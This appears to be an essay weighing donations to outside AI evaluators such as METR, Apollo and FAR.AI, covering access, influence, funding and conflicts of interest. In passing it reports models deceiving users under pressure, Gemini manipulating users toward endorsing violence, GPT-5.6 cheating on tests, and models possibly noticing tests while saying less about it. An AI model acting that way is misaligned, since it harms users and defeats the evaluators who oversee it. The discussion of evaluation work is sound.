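The blogger thezvi, who has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund decide on grants, gives more weight to METR's work with companies. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), he calls METR the "gold standard" for outside tests of dangerous abilities and wants labs to have "no excuse not to use them". He seems to think that donations should make access possible and that the benefit is the information METR produces. When he recommends Apollo, he cites its potential to raise alarms that people notice, and its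 demonstration at a British safety summit that a model under pressure could deceive its users.

METR itself mentions access more readily. In 2024 the Audacious Project, a group of philanthropic funders, helped raise about $38 million for a joint project by METR and the research institute RAND, including about $17 million for METR. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) lists the evaluation of o1-preview among its recent work. METR's later reports to donors describe its test of GPT-5 as "a big step forward" in assessing risk and its access to four companies' internal models as "unprecedented". These claims about what METR could learn are largely justified, but a donor could easily read them as claims about what companies did in response.

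METR announced on 14 August 2026 that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. Its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report republished by Formosa Deportiva. Commitments may cover several years, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the increase is large.

The money came before METR and Redwood published their report on Hugging Face, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, and METR received employee-level access at Anthropic, so none of these can explain it unless donors knew about them in advance. The study of four companies' internal models appeared during the six months and may have helped. METR has said what the money will fund, including work on monitoring, incidents and the speed of AI research, but the donors' reasons do not seem to be public. It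 would be a mistake to treat the $71 million as informed people's judgment of METR's influence.

More money may also buy less than donors hope. In September, Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reported that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising.

Founders Pledge, which directs donations by entrepreneurs, gave a different kind of reason for a $500,000 grant to another evaluator, FAR.AI. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused direct requests to do so. After FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests for manipulation and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026). Google might have planned some of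 this already, but a donor can ask Google about a specific finding and a measured change, which is a much better starting point than a list of partnerships.

### Access as a step towards later influence

The best argument for valuing access is that an evaluator may need years of access before it can influence a dangerous release. It has to learn how a company trains and monitors its models, develop tests that work on them, and show that it can keep secrets. METR went from informal pilots in 2023 to a team inside Anthropic in late 2026. METR probably would not have reached that position if it had refused every early test because it lacked power.

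Access may be weak evidence of influence today and still lead to influence later. A company might change nothing after ten reassuring reports because nothing needed fixing, then take a warning in the eleventh seriously because it has learned to trust the evaluator. Donors who wait for proof that an evaluator has stopped a dangerous launch could fund that evaluator too late.

Governments may also give evaluators more authority. In September 2026, California's governor signed two bills on organisations that independently verify AI companies' safety. One of the bills creates a state registry of AI auditors. A bill in Congress also provides for such organisations. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, has proposed that governments license evaluators to test whether companies meet safety criteria. METR's and Apollo's experience with unreleased models would be useful for this work, and their standing would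 no longer depend entirely on being invited by companies.

This is a good reason to support access, but it is still a forecast. Neither evaluator has gained a say over release, and companies can keep offering pilots without giving them one. 80,000 Hours noted that METR would repeat its study of internal models with any companies willing to take part, so those with the most to hide could decline. Evaluators can also have influence without access, since an embarrassing finding about a public model can lead a company to change it.

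The same years of access could also make an evaluator less critical. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked in the CNBC report whether an auditor that published an unfavourable report would stop getting work. METR does not depend on fees, but its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it was "definitely not immune" from conflicting incentives. Her examples included the free access that several labs gave METR for research, even when it was not evaluating a particular model. She also said METR was open to some donations from lab employees, though it now refuses them.

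The concern extends to METR's staff and funders. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised METR's ties to people and investors connected with Anthropic. Some METR employees used to work at the companies it evaluates. They may understand a lab's weaknesses better than anyone else, but they may also believe its explanations too readily.

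Readers of a published report can't easily tell whether the evaluator softened it. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out, METR spent a good part of its short summary on GPT-5.6 Sol explaining why OpenAI's disclosures of bad behaviour were reassuring. METR's argument was sensible. Apollo, which also had early access, found that the model mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. If the model was noticing tests just as often without saying so, METR's reassurance would be weaker.

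METR has admitted that worries about future access affected parts of its Hugging Face report, which is stronger evidence of softening. But METR has also published criticism that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to avoid, including a finding that the company had not adequately supported its case on automated research. The pressure therefore seems to affect emphasis and wording more than whether METR criticises a company.

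If an evaluator depends on a company for its next test, donors should discount a reassuring verdict on that company somewhat and take a critical one more seriously. They can also reduce the dependence by funding work that needs no company's permission, such as tests of public models and research on better methods. An evaluator with enough of this work could lose access to a company's unreleased models and still do useful work.
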